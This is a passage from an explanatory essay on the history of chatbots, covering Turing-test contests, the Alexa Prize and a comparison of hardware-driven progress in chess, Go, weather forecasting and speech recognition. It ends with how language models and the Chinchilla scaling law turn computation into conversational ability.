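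Turing never called 30 per cent a pass mark, and a perfect imitation would do much better. Goostman fooled ten of thirty judges, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere between about 20 and 50 per cent, so the rise from 29 to 33 per cent could easily be luck. Earlier chatbots had also passed 30 per cent. PC Therapist scored 50 per cent in 1991, under easier rules, and a version of Cleverbot got 59 per cent of 1,334 votes, many of them from spectators, at a festival in India in 2011.

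The programmers, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, had started work on Goostman in 2001. They presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig. Veselov explained that a boy of that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". Judges could attribute the odd English to his writing in a second language, and the gaps in his knowledge and his habit of changing the subject to his age. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", followed by a smiley and a question about Aaronson's job. A judge who believed in the boy could take this reply as cheek, though it would have given the program away if it had posed as an adult native speaker.

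PARRY's paranoia had excused its failures in the same way, and Shieber had named the trick "PARRY's finesse" two decades earlier. Goostman's character lowered the standard that judges applied, and some of the 33 per cent must come from that. How much is hard to say, because nobody seems to have presented the same program to a second group of judges as, for example, an adult native speaker of English.

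### ELIZA against five later chatbots

The contests never put ELIZA up against its successors, but *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) reports a direct comparison from 2012. The researchers asked 116 people, mostly students in Britain, Spain and China, to chat online with a web version of ELIZA and five prominent chatbots, and to score each for conversational ability. A score of 0 meant poor and machinelike, 50 good but still machinelike, and 100 humanlike. Some judges could not reach every program, and some did not state a first language, so the columns below come from slightly different groups.

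| Program | Mean score | Judges with English as first language | Other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA (web version) | 24.9 | 22.2 | 25.7 |
| Ultra Hal | 40.2 | 29.3 | 41.8 |
| JFred | 46.4 | 41.6 | 47.2 |
| Elbot | 49.1 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| Cleverbot | 62.2 | 53.3 | 66.0 |
| Eugene Goostman | 63.6 | 52.5 | 68.5 |

Shah and colleagues found that the best modern programs scored about 40 points higher than ELIZA on a 100-point scale of conversational performance. They concluded from the ratio of the scores that these programs were two and a half times better at conversation. But zero on the scale is just the label for the worst kind of performance, so the ratio is not meaningful and only the difference in points is supported by the data.

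The paper's significance tests do not show whether the other chatbots beat ELIZA, since they appear to compare male with female judges. ELIZA's p-value is 0.991, which fits the nearly identical scores that men and women gave it in the sample behind the tests. Cleverbot scored 37 points higher than ELIZA but has a p-value of 0.599, which would make no sense if the test compared the two chatbots. The means and spreads in the appendix are enough to make that comparison. Even Ultra Hal, the weakest of the five, beat ELIZA by more than four standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

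Bias is a more serious worry. The score sheet identified ELIZA as a virtual psychotherapist from 1965, while the other five programs had anonymous addresses. Judges could award 100 if they suspected a hidden human, and they had no reason to suspect one behind ELIZA. The web version may also have been a poor copy. In a sample exchange it produced "Do you wish to to know what me?", a pronoun-swapping error that may or may not come from Weizenbaum's original program. ELIZA was also written to play a therapist, so it would disappoint anyone who asked about its family or taste in music. All of this would have lowered ELIZA's score, but nobody can tell from the data by how much.

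There was no human partner to show what score a real person would get. Individual judges also disagreed widely. One gave ELIZA 100 and Elbot 10. Another gave Goostman 20 and complained that it was self-absorbed and learned nothing about the person it was talking to. Judges whose first language was not English scored Goostman 16 points higher than native speakers did. Goostman's foreign-boy character probably explains little of that gap, because these judges also scored Cleverbot and Ultra Hal about 13 points higher.

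Chatbots very likely improved between 1966 and 2012, while computers became millions of times faster. But among native English speakers, the best program in 2012 scored 53, barely above "good but still machinelike".

### The Alexa Prize

Hobbyists wrote most of the programs in the Loebner contests, so perhaps chatbots only needed money and better equipment to improve. From 2017, Amazon's Alexa Prize gave teams of university students grants and free use of Amazon's cloud computers to build "socialbots" that would chat about popular topics through Alexa, the company's voice assistant. Owners of Alexa devices had millions of conversations with the programs and could rate them out of five. Amazon offered a million dollars to the university whose team built a socialbot that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for twenty minutes and earn a rating of at least 4.

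The 2017 winner, from the University of Washington, averaged about ten minutes in the final and a rating of 3.2. The 2018 winner, from the University of California, Davis, averaged ten minutes and 3.1. Emory University won in 2020 with a higher rating, 3.8, but its conversations averaged only seven and a half minutes. In 2021 the Czech Technical University won with an average of about fourteen minutes and a rating of 3.3. None of these winners met the target for either length or rating.

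Duration and rating moved in opposite directions in 2020 and again in 2021, so it is hard to say which of the later winners was better at conversation. A long conversation may mean that the judge is enjoying it, or that the program is good at prompting another reply. The task was harder than Loebner's in that the programs had to cope with speech recognition errors, but easier in that socialbots did not have to convince anyone they were human. The early winners relied heavily on conversations that students had planned by hand for each topic, and used machine learning mainly to work out what the user wanted. By 2020 some finalists were generating part of their replies with language models, so the later results did not come entirely from the older methods.

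### Why was progress so slow?

Lack of money is one plausible explanation. In *The dead dream of chatbots*, an essay written after the 2017 Loebner contest, Brant argued that chatbots had never found a good business use, so no large company had put serious resources into them. He thought that backing from Google or Amazon might have produced "an advancement or two". Loebner's annual award was usually a few thousand dollars, and hardly anyone could make a career of winning it. The Alexa Prize came about as close as anything to testing this explanation. Amazon supplied money, computers and users, but the winners' conversations still lasted only about ten minutes in the first two years. That is evidence against the idea that only money was missing, although student teams working for a year or so were a small effort compared with what companies later spent on language models.

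Shieber's spring analogy suggests that the contest itself was at fault, and it did reward tricks. Christian describes a 1996 program that spent three minutes of a conversation telling jokes, the second after the judge had complained about the first. Organisers also encouraged judges to chat like strangers on a plane, and such small talk is predictable enough for a programmer to prepare for. This explains why entrants built the programs they did, but not why nobody entered a better one. The rules allowed a program that could follow a conversation, but nobody had one, inside the contest or outside it. Once the topic limit was removed, such a program would easily have beaten the joke-tellers and had a fair chance of winning $25,000.

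Chatbot tests were too crude to detect a gain of a few per cent a year, but they could hardly have missed a large one. The Loebner contests had few judges and kept changing their rules, Goostman had only thirty judges, and Shah and colleagues had no human baseline. Anybody could also read the transcripts. Brant did, and found the winner and runner-up of 2017 "comically robotic". He overstated his case by claiming that no judge had ever taken a program for a human. Judges had done so in 1991 and 2008, but that error doesn't affect his impression of the 2017 programs.

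The remaining explanation is that the methods had no good way to use more computing power. Christian noted that nearly every chatbot since ELIZA, including those he faced in 2009, reused some form of its technique of matching the input to a template. Hand-written patterns were limited by how many people could write, as A.L.I.C.E. had already shown. Programs that collected their lines automatically are a better test of this explanation, because they could at least use more storage.

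Ultra Hal was one of these. Its author, Robert Medeksza, told Shah and colleagues that it had stored about 15 million sentences from 2.4 million conversations and was adding 15,000 a day, some of them from Twitter. It still finished behind JFred, a mainly rule-based program by Robby Garner, who had won the Loebner Prize in 1998 and 1999. Medeksza had looked into Ultra Hal's stranger replies and found that the database often already contained a good reply, but the program had ranked a worse one above it. A faster computer would not have fixed this, because the program lacked a reliable way to judge which sentence fitted the conversation. Medeksza's remedy was to have users mark replies with a thumbs up or down, which again meant relying on people.

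Cleverbot is harder to fit into this account. It too recycled what users typed, some 3.3 million exchanges a day by 2013, and it scored 16 points above JFred. Rollo Carpenter said that it examined the whole conversation before each reply, which takes more computation than looking at the last line. So perhaps storage and speed did help here, but nobody tested this by running Cleverbot with a tenth of its data or on a slower machine. Its most detailed critic in the comparison gave it 50 and found that it expressed feelings well to avoid "more than basic discussion".

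Of the four explanations, the limits of the methods account for the most. Money and better contests would have helped, but mainly by attracting people who might look for another method. We cannot tell from the chatbot record why a better method took so long to arrive. Researchers may not have thought of one, or they may have had the outline of one but lacked the computing power to make it work. If they lacked the computing power, hardware was holding machine conversation back all along, even though faster hardware did not improve the chatbots that existed.

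### The verdict that chatbots had stalled

People kept saying that chatbots were making no progress. Epstein said so in 1991, and in late 2002 Loebner told Salon that the entries in his own contest were "pretty gruesome" and that he didn't much like chatting with them. Brant declared that the dream of chatbots "has been laid to rest in the mid-2010s". These judgements describe the programs fairly well. Brant also guessed that the neural networks of his day probably could not solve the problem either, and that it would take a machine with much more general intelligence.

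Optimists' predictions were no more accurate. In 1991, the organisers of the first Loebner contest said they were confident a system would pass within 10 to 20 years. That period ended in 2011, and in the 2009 contest no program won a vote.

In *Chatbots: Still Dumb After All These Years* (2022), the economist Gary Smith tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. Two of the replies were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. When he asked who the president of the United States was, he got evasive answers and, once, "Lincoln". Smith concluded that such programs find statistical patterns in words but cannot know what the words mean, because they never experience the world.

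He had found real faults, and a model that contradicts itself on a plain question of fact is unreliable. But he also wrote that GPT-3 "often generates impressive human-like social conversation", which chatbot builders had been trying to achieve since ELIZA. He dismissed this as an illusion of understanding. That was reasonable for his purposes, because he was worried about people trusting computers with hiring and loan decisions, but the concession mattered more than the title for forecasting machine conversation.

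The essay first appeared on 3 January 2022. The website Mind Matters republished it at the end of December as one of its most popular pieces of the year, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

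## Which tasks did improve with faster hardware in the same years, and why?

In 1967 a chess program entered a human tournament for the first time and scored one draw and four losses. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion. Chatbots gained little from the same three decades of hardware growth. Chess is the best example for explaining the difference, because it is easy to estimate roughly how much a faster computer will improve a chess program.

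### Search in chess

A chess program chooses a move by trying each possible move, each reply the opponent could make, each answer to that reply, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the positions at the end of these lines, largely by counting the pieces, and picks the move that secures the best score against the opponent's best play. Programmers measure depth in half-moves, each of which is one player's move. The scoring can be crude because extra depth corrects many of its mistakes. For example, a program that stops searching just after its queen takes a pawn counts the capture as a gain, but if it searches one half-move deeper, it finds that the opponent can take the queen.

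If every position allows b moves, looking d half-moves ahead leads to b^d positions. In chess, b averages about 35, so eight half-moves lead to 35^8, or about two trillion positions. A program can skip most of them. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, then tries another and finds that the opponent can reply by capturing its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because one good reply is enough to refute it. If the program examines the strongest moves first, this pruning cuts the effective value of b to about the square root of 35, or roughly 6, so eight half-moves take about 1.7 million positions.

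Experience with real programs gave a similar figure. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn, who wrote several books on computer chess, that a program must run six times faster to search one half-move deeper. At that rate, a computer a million times faster would search log(1,000,000) / log(6), or about 7.7, half-moves deeper. Without pruning, it would gain only 3.9.

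A program that examines 200 positions a second, for example, gets through 36,000 in three minutes, enough to look nearly six half-moves ahead. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. With the same pruning, it would look between 13 and 14 half-moves ahead in three minutes, although in practice it followed some lines much further than others.

Each additional half-move multiplies a chess program's work by only about 6, whereas each additional word multiplied a chatbot's stored replies by 20,000. Probably more important, the chess program generates positions itself from the rules, so nobody has to write them in.

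Around 1950 Turing devised a chess-playing procedure that looked two moves ahead. No available computer could run it, so he worked through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. A computer of 2017 would need less than five milliseconds, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The extra speed would not improve the procedure's play, because it would still look only two moves ahead and choose the same moves. Later chess programmers could let the search go as deep as the available time allowed, so a faster computer could look further ahead.

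### What the extra computation was worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76 per cent of the points in their games. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other that differed only in how deep they searched. Grace reports that each extra level of search added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above 2,000. If the gain had stayed at 200 points per level, a million times more computation would have added about 1,500 points, roughly the difference between a casual player and a grandmaster.

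In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern chess program would play on old computers. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine, then had it play slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He estimated that on a 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, it would have matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov. On machines slower than the 486, Stockfish's advantage over the older programs shrank.

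*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the work more carefully, using measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors instead of general speed ratings. This moved the date at which a home computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Home computers running the chess programs of their own day matched him in about 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware improvement.

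The repeat also showed that extra computation improved play less when the engine already had a lot of it. Hippke started Stockfish at 17.5 million positions per move, where its rating was 3,302, and kept halving the number. The first six halvings together lowered the rating by 272 points. The next six, which brought Stockfish down to about 4,300 positions per move, lowered it by 1,127. The first halving lowered it by only 14 points, which could easily be chance in a match of 100 games, but chance cannot explain the difference between the first six halvings and the next six.

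How well old programs play on new computers proved harder to measure. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) describes a match between Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s running on a modern computer, and a recent version of Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, which gives a poor measure of the gap, since a program that loses every game could be 1,000 rating points weaker or 2,000.

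Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. Over those years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running the program, and that much extra computation gained the 2013 version 189 rating points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish developers' own tests. He therefore credited hardware with 30 to 50 per cent of the progress and software with the rest.

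He also found that the old version needed 32 times as much computation, or five doublings, to draw level. This is hard to reconcile with the other result, because three doublings closed at most half the gap and two more closed the rest, although later doublings usually bring less. Counted in doublings, hardware supplied three of the five, or 60 per cent. The games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less. The experiment therefore supports only a rough estimate that hardware closed about half the gap.

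### Weather forecasts, Go and other tasks

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five fields. For each, they collected records of how well programs or forecasters had performed and how much computing power had been used. They then fitted a straight line of performance against the logarithm of computing power and calculated how much of the variation in performance it accounted for.

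| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation accounted for | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Temperature error, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F lower | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 |
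| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

In all five fields, each tenfold increase in computing power produced about the same gain, so steady improvement required exponential growth in it. Falling prices made this growth affordable for decades, but Thompson and colleagues expect progress to become much more expensive as Moore's law fades.

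Weather forecasting uses extra computation directly. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates from the laws of physics how the air in each box affects its neighbours. Smaller boxes give a better approximation, but halving their size in every direction takes about eight times as much computation. The European weather centre's boxes shrank from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Forecasters also run the calculation dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results spread. The average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. At the growth rate in the paper, computing power increased tenfold about eight times over that period, so the error fell by roughly a third of a degree for each tenfold increase.

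The results for oil and protein folding are much less reliable. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding reported enough to estimate their computing power. For oil, the researchers wanted to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. Its computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase should have raised its success rate by more than 220 points. This estimate is possible only because the paper also treats drilling as getting harder by 14 percentage points a year, as companies use up the easy sites. The 43-point figure therefore depends heavily on that correction.

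Even the better-supported percentages don't measure how much of the improvement hardware caused. The line for chess accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, but programming methods improved alongside computing power over the same sixty years, so the line picks up some of their effect too. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They defend the causal claim by pointing to experiments in the fields themselves. American forecasters, for instance, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and see whether the forecast improves before they ask for a bigger computer. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't establish what share of the improvement it caused.

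Hippke's experiment gives some idea of how much the methods mattered, because he kept the program the same. At the top of its range, Stockfish 8 gained about 100 rating points from sixteen times more computation, much less than the historical average of 242 points for ten times more. Actual ratings kept climbing partly because programmers replaced their programs as the old ones gained less from added computation.

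In Go, computing power accounts for only about half of the variation, probably because programs also needed a better way to score positions. Go has far more possible moves than chess, but the bigger obstacle was that nobody could write a good rule for scoring a position. Counting pieces is a poor guide to who is winning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2006 programmers began using a method called Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many partly random games from a position to the end and counts how many it wins. That count gave the program a usable score without anybody having to define what makes a position good.

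A Go program could now use more computation by playing more of these games. Grace describes tests in which doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65 per cent of the time. AlphaGo, which added neural networks, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that it used at least 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. Hut's prediction was off by about eighty years, mainly because the method changed.

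### How much came from better algorithms

Grace wrote her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which wanted to know how fast software can improve. She looked at logic puzzles, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gains.

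For chess, she found that programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with roughly half the gain coming from hardware. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades, again with about half from hardware. The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power increased ten-thousand-fold, but she could not tell how much of the growth in digits came from hardware.

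Grace called her report "a collection of first glances" and gave several reasons for caution. People are more likely to report on fields that have improved quickly. In competitions for programs that solve logic puzzles, performance rose by 5 to 15 per cent a year. But a researcher who wanted to illustrate progress had also published solving times for puzzles he chose himself, and the time for one fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001. For physics simulations, her only examples were ones that others had picked afterwards to show off gains from software.

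Separating the effects of hardware and software was difficult even in chess, which has better records than almost any other field. Ratings on a Swedish list of chess programs hardly changed between 2007 and 2012 except for one large jump, when the testers moved to a faster computer at about the same time that a much stronger program appeared. The list alone cannot show how much each contributed. Levy and Newborn had tried to confirm the value of 200 points per level by showing that it accounted for all the progress between 1978 and 1989. Grace pointed out that this would mean chess software had not improved at all in eleven years, which she found implausible.

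Her caution about measurement matters most for conversation. Qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. She noted that it is easier to test voice recognition in one setting than to find out how many settings it works in. Her figures therefore probably overstate progress in the things people care about, and we can learn little from them about tasks for which nobody had a good measure.

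### Speech recognition

Speech recognition improved for years, stalled, and then improved again. It is usually measured by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The recognisers of the 1990s relied on statistics about sounds and about which words tend to follow one another, and they could make use of more recordings, text and processing time. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate on broadcast news had fallen from 16.2 to 13.5 per cent in a year. The best system that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording had an error rate of 16.1 per cent, which suggests that extra computation helped, although the faster systems may have differed in other ways.

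In *Rest in Peas* (May 2010), the writer Robert Fortner declared that this progress was over. He claimed that accuracy had levelled off at about 80 per cent in 2001, far below the 98 per cent that people achieved, and that "adding data or computing power made no difference". He thought earlier progress had come mainly from faster computers and more text, while the core methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Those methods picked the most likely words without understanding what the speaker meant. Fortner concluded that the approach had reached a dead end and that government agencies had quietly given up on it.

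Within days, Econlib's economics blog (2010) cited the essay as evidence against Kurzweil's kind of forecast, arguing that raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems. A reader replied that Fortner had chosen his evidence badly. His chart used a series of tests on telephone conversations that ended in 2002, so it could hardly show what happened afterwards, and results in another series had continued to improve until 2004. Fortner had also written that NIST, the US standards institute, stopped testing conversational speech, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone conversations in 2003 and 2004, and on speech in meetings as late as 2009.

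Roberto Pieraccini, who worked in the industry, objected in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure means nothing without a context. Commercial systems got more than 90 per cent of words right when callers were making train reservations or checking a bank balance. He added that research money had moved to other speech projects after 2001 rather than disappearing, and guessed that some student would eventually find "a smarter recipe". He was right about accuracy and funding, but his examples were narrow tasks. Fortner had been writing about unrestricted speech, where a good conventional system still got about a quarter of the words wrong.

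Speech recognition was one task that improved. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the statistical model of speech sounds with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs match the examples it is given. On recordings of telephone calls, the word error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Eversole and colleagues, 2012) reported 14.4 per cent for a network trained on 2,000 hours of speech, against 19.6 per cent for a conventional system. Seide later called the change, which he had helped bring about, arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition, and the error rates give him good grounds for the claim.

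Neural networks already existed, but graphics processors, chips designed for video games, made it practical to train networks with many layers on hundreds of hours of speech. Training requires an enormous number of multiplications, many of which can run at the same time, and graphics processors do this much faster than ordinary processors. Training methods had also improved. Dahl et al. (2011), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*, trace the renewed interest in such networks to a better way of setting their weights before the main training begins. The error rates do not separate the effect of the chips from that of the training methods, but older recognisers also had access to faster computers and gained much less from them.

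By 2016 Microsoft was claiming that its system transcribed conversation as accurately as people did. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) included the test recordings in the ordinary workload of professional transcribers. In conversations between strangers, the transcribers got 5.9 per cent of words wrong and Microsoft's system got 5.8 per cent wrong. In calls between friends and relatives, the error rates were 11.3 per cent for the transcribers and 11.0 per cent for the system. They note that the basic network structures had been well known for a long time but had only recently become the best available.

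IBM researchers disputed the claim in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They measured human transcribers again and concluded that machines had not quite caught up on calls between strangers, and that parity on calls between friends and relatives was "a distant dream". They disagreed about how accurately people transcribe, but nobody disputed that machines had improved enormously since 2010. Fortner had described the old method fairly well, but he mistook its limits for those of speech recognition itself, and the method's replacement appeared the same year he wrote.

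### What the improving tasks had in common

These tasks improved because each had a method that could use more computation. A chess program looked further ahead, a weather program divided the atmosphere into smaller boxes, and a Go program simulated more games to the end. Speech researchers could train a larger network on more recordings. Moravec had noticed that abilities like these kept pace with hardware, and this depended on the methods as much as on the tasks. Go programs gained much more from faster computers once they had Monte Carlo tree search, and speech recognition gained more once it had trainable deep networks.

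Each task also had a score for judging whether the different output was better. A chess program that examines more positions, for example, has a rough but useful score for judging them. MegaHAL had no such score, so generating more replies did not help it choose a sensible one.

Researchers also need a score to tell whether a change to the program has helped. The developers of Stockfish test their changes by having versions of the program play thousands of very fast games against each other, with no human involved. Speech recognition had stalled even though researchers could score a transcript against the correct words, but that score let them see at once that neural networks had cut errors by a third.

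Historians can graph progress only on tasks that had a good scoring method, so examples like these tend to leave out tasks that improved without anyone measuring them. Still, the lack of a score handicapped people writing chatbots. To learn whether a change had improved the conversation, they needed people to talk to the program, and the Loebner contest offered them a few judges once a year.

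## How do language models turn computation into conversation?

Chatbot programmers had no quick way to score a reply, so they could not use a faster computer to find better ones. Builders of language models instead score how well a program predicts the next word of text that people have already written. A computer can calculate this score billions of times without asking anyone's opinion. But the score does not measure how well a program converses, so its usefulness for improving conversation depends on how closely prediction and conversation are related.

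### Predicting the next word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the computer adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer at each point is the next token.

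Researchers call the score the loss. It is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If P is one in eight, the loss for that token is ln 8, or about 2.08. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. MegaHAL calculated almost the same quantity as the loss for its keywords, but it picked the most surprising replies, whereas training lowers a language model's loss.

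Counting word sequences, as MegaHAL did, does not work for long stretches, because hardly any conversation of seven messages occurs twice. A neural network calculates its probabilities from weights rather than from a table of past conversations. It uses the same weights for every text, so training on one conversation also changes its predictions in others. Most language models are now transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that can draw directly on all the earlier tokens, up to a limit, when predicting the next one.

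A model needs more than grammar to predict dialogue well. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), the paper on Google's chatbot Meena, gives the example of someone who says they like films, mostly science fiction, and is asked which is their favourite. A good prediction of the answer depends on the topic (a favourite film, not a favourite food), the speaker (the one who likes science fiction has to answer) and a fact about the world (*Back to the Future* is a science fiction film). A model that misses any of these will give more probability to unlikely answers and have a higher loss.

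The same is true of Weizenbaum's example of the man who says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife. A listener is quite likely to ask about the contradiction, so connecting the two remarks helps a model predict the next line, and no programmer has to foresee that particular pair of sentences.

But training rewards such connections only when they affect the next token. Most tokens depend largely on grammar and the last few words, so a model can reach a fairly low loss while still mixing up who said what. Consistency may therefore improve late in training, after most of the reduction in loss has occurred.

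### Taking turns

A trained language model continues whatever text it receives. If that text is an unfinished conversation, the model will write the user's next message as readily as its own. Developers therefore add markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The chat program sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the model generates a reply one token at a time. When the model produces the marker for the end of a turn, the program stops it and waits for the user. The program then adds the user's message to the text and runs the model on the whole text again. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so it can refer to an earlier remark only if the program sends that remark again.

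In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe a later Google model that they trained further on examples in this format. A marker separated the conversation from the reply, and they counted only the loss on the reply. They also found that they could give the model a role with just an opening line. When conversations began with "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?", raters judged 85 per cent of the replies to be in character even from a version that had only learned to predict text. They found only 18 per cent of that version's replies helpful. When someone asked how tall it was, for example, it replied that the user was probably not worthy of such information. Raters found 65 per cent of the replies helpful from the version with further training.

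The program also needs a way to choose a reply using the model's probabilities. Picking the most probable reply overall gives dull results. When Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena why it liked the ocean and searched for the most probable replies, they got ten variations on "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Results were better when Meena drew 20 replies at random, in proportion to its probabilities, and then used the most probable of the 20.

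This is nearly the opposite of MegaHAL's method. Drawing 20 replies instead of one raised Meena's ratings by about ten percentage points, but drawing 400 made the replies less sensible than drawing 20. A faster computer would therefore have helped little at this stage, and the large gains had to come from training.

### How much computation lowers the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a short formula fitted the results:

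L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens used in training. A token that the model processes twice counts twice, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is completely predictable.
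- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows, but E stays constant.

Training a language model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, then about four more operations to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

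Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They read each model's loss from the colour of its dot on a chart in the original paper, and found that the published formula fitted the dots badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical amount of text. The original researchers had also averaged their errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of them confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

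Hoffmann and colleagues also reported too narrow an uncertainty range for one exponent, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which recovered the data from the same chart with a more exact method, also found that the range should be more than forty times wider. Neither reanalysis changed the main practical finding that developers should increase model size and training text in about equal proportion. The corrected fit gives an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter.

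To see how much a hundredfold increase in training compute lowers the loss, take a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and make both the model and its training text ten times larger. With the corrected constants, the formula gives:

| | Smaller model | 100 times the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion |
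| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^21 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 0.1815 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^β | 0.1746 | 0.0752 |
| Loss (L) | 2.1733 | 1.9739 |
| Perplexity | 8.8 | 7.2 |

The loss falls by 0.20, or 9 per cent. The original constants would have given a fall of 0.25. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.09, because the first has already removed more than half of the loss above E.

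A hundred times as much computation lowers the loss by only nine per cent, but the gain applies to every token. A fall of 0.20 means that the larger model gives the actual next token about 22 per cent more probability on average. These gains multiply, so the larger model gives a 20-token reply written by a person about fifty times the probability that the smaller one does. The formula has no term for the quality of conversation, so it cannot be used to calculate how much better the larger model converses.

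The correction matters most for E. The 70-billion-parameter model's loss is about 0.25 above the floor under the original constants and 0.16 under the corrected ones. The estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, so nobody can say very precisely how much loss larger models could still remove. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their results that the formula leaves out, which makes predictions for much larger models less certain.

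Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had fitted an earlier scaling law in 2020, with similarly slow gains. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, and halving the loss would have taken about 10,000 times as many parameters. The law was influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train a few cheap models and predict the loss of an expensive one. Chatbot authors in the 1990s had nothing like this. Companies could now know in advance that buying much more computing power would lower the loss, though they could not tell from the law what else it would change.

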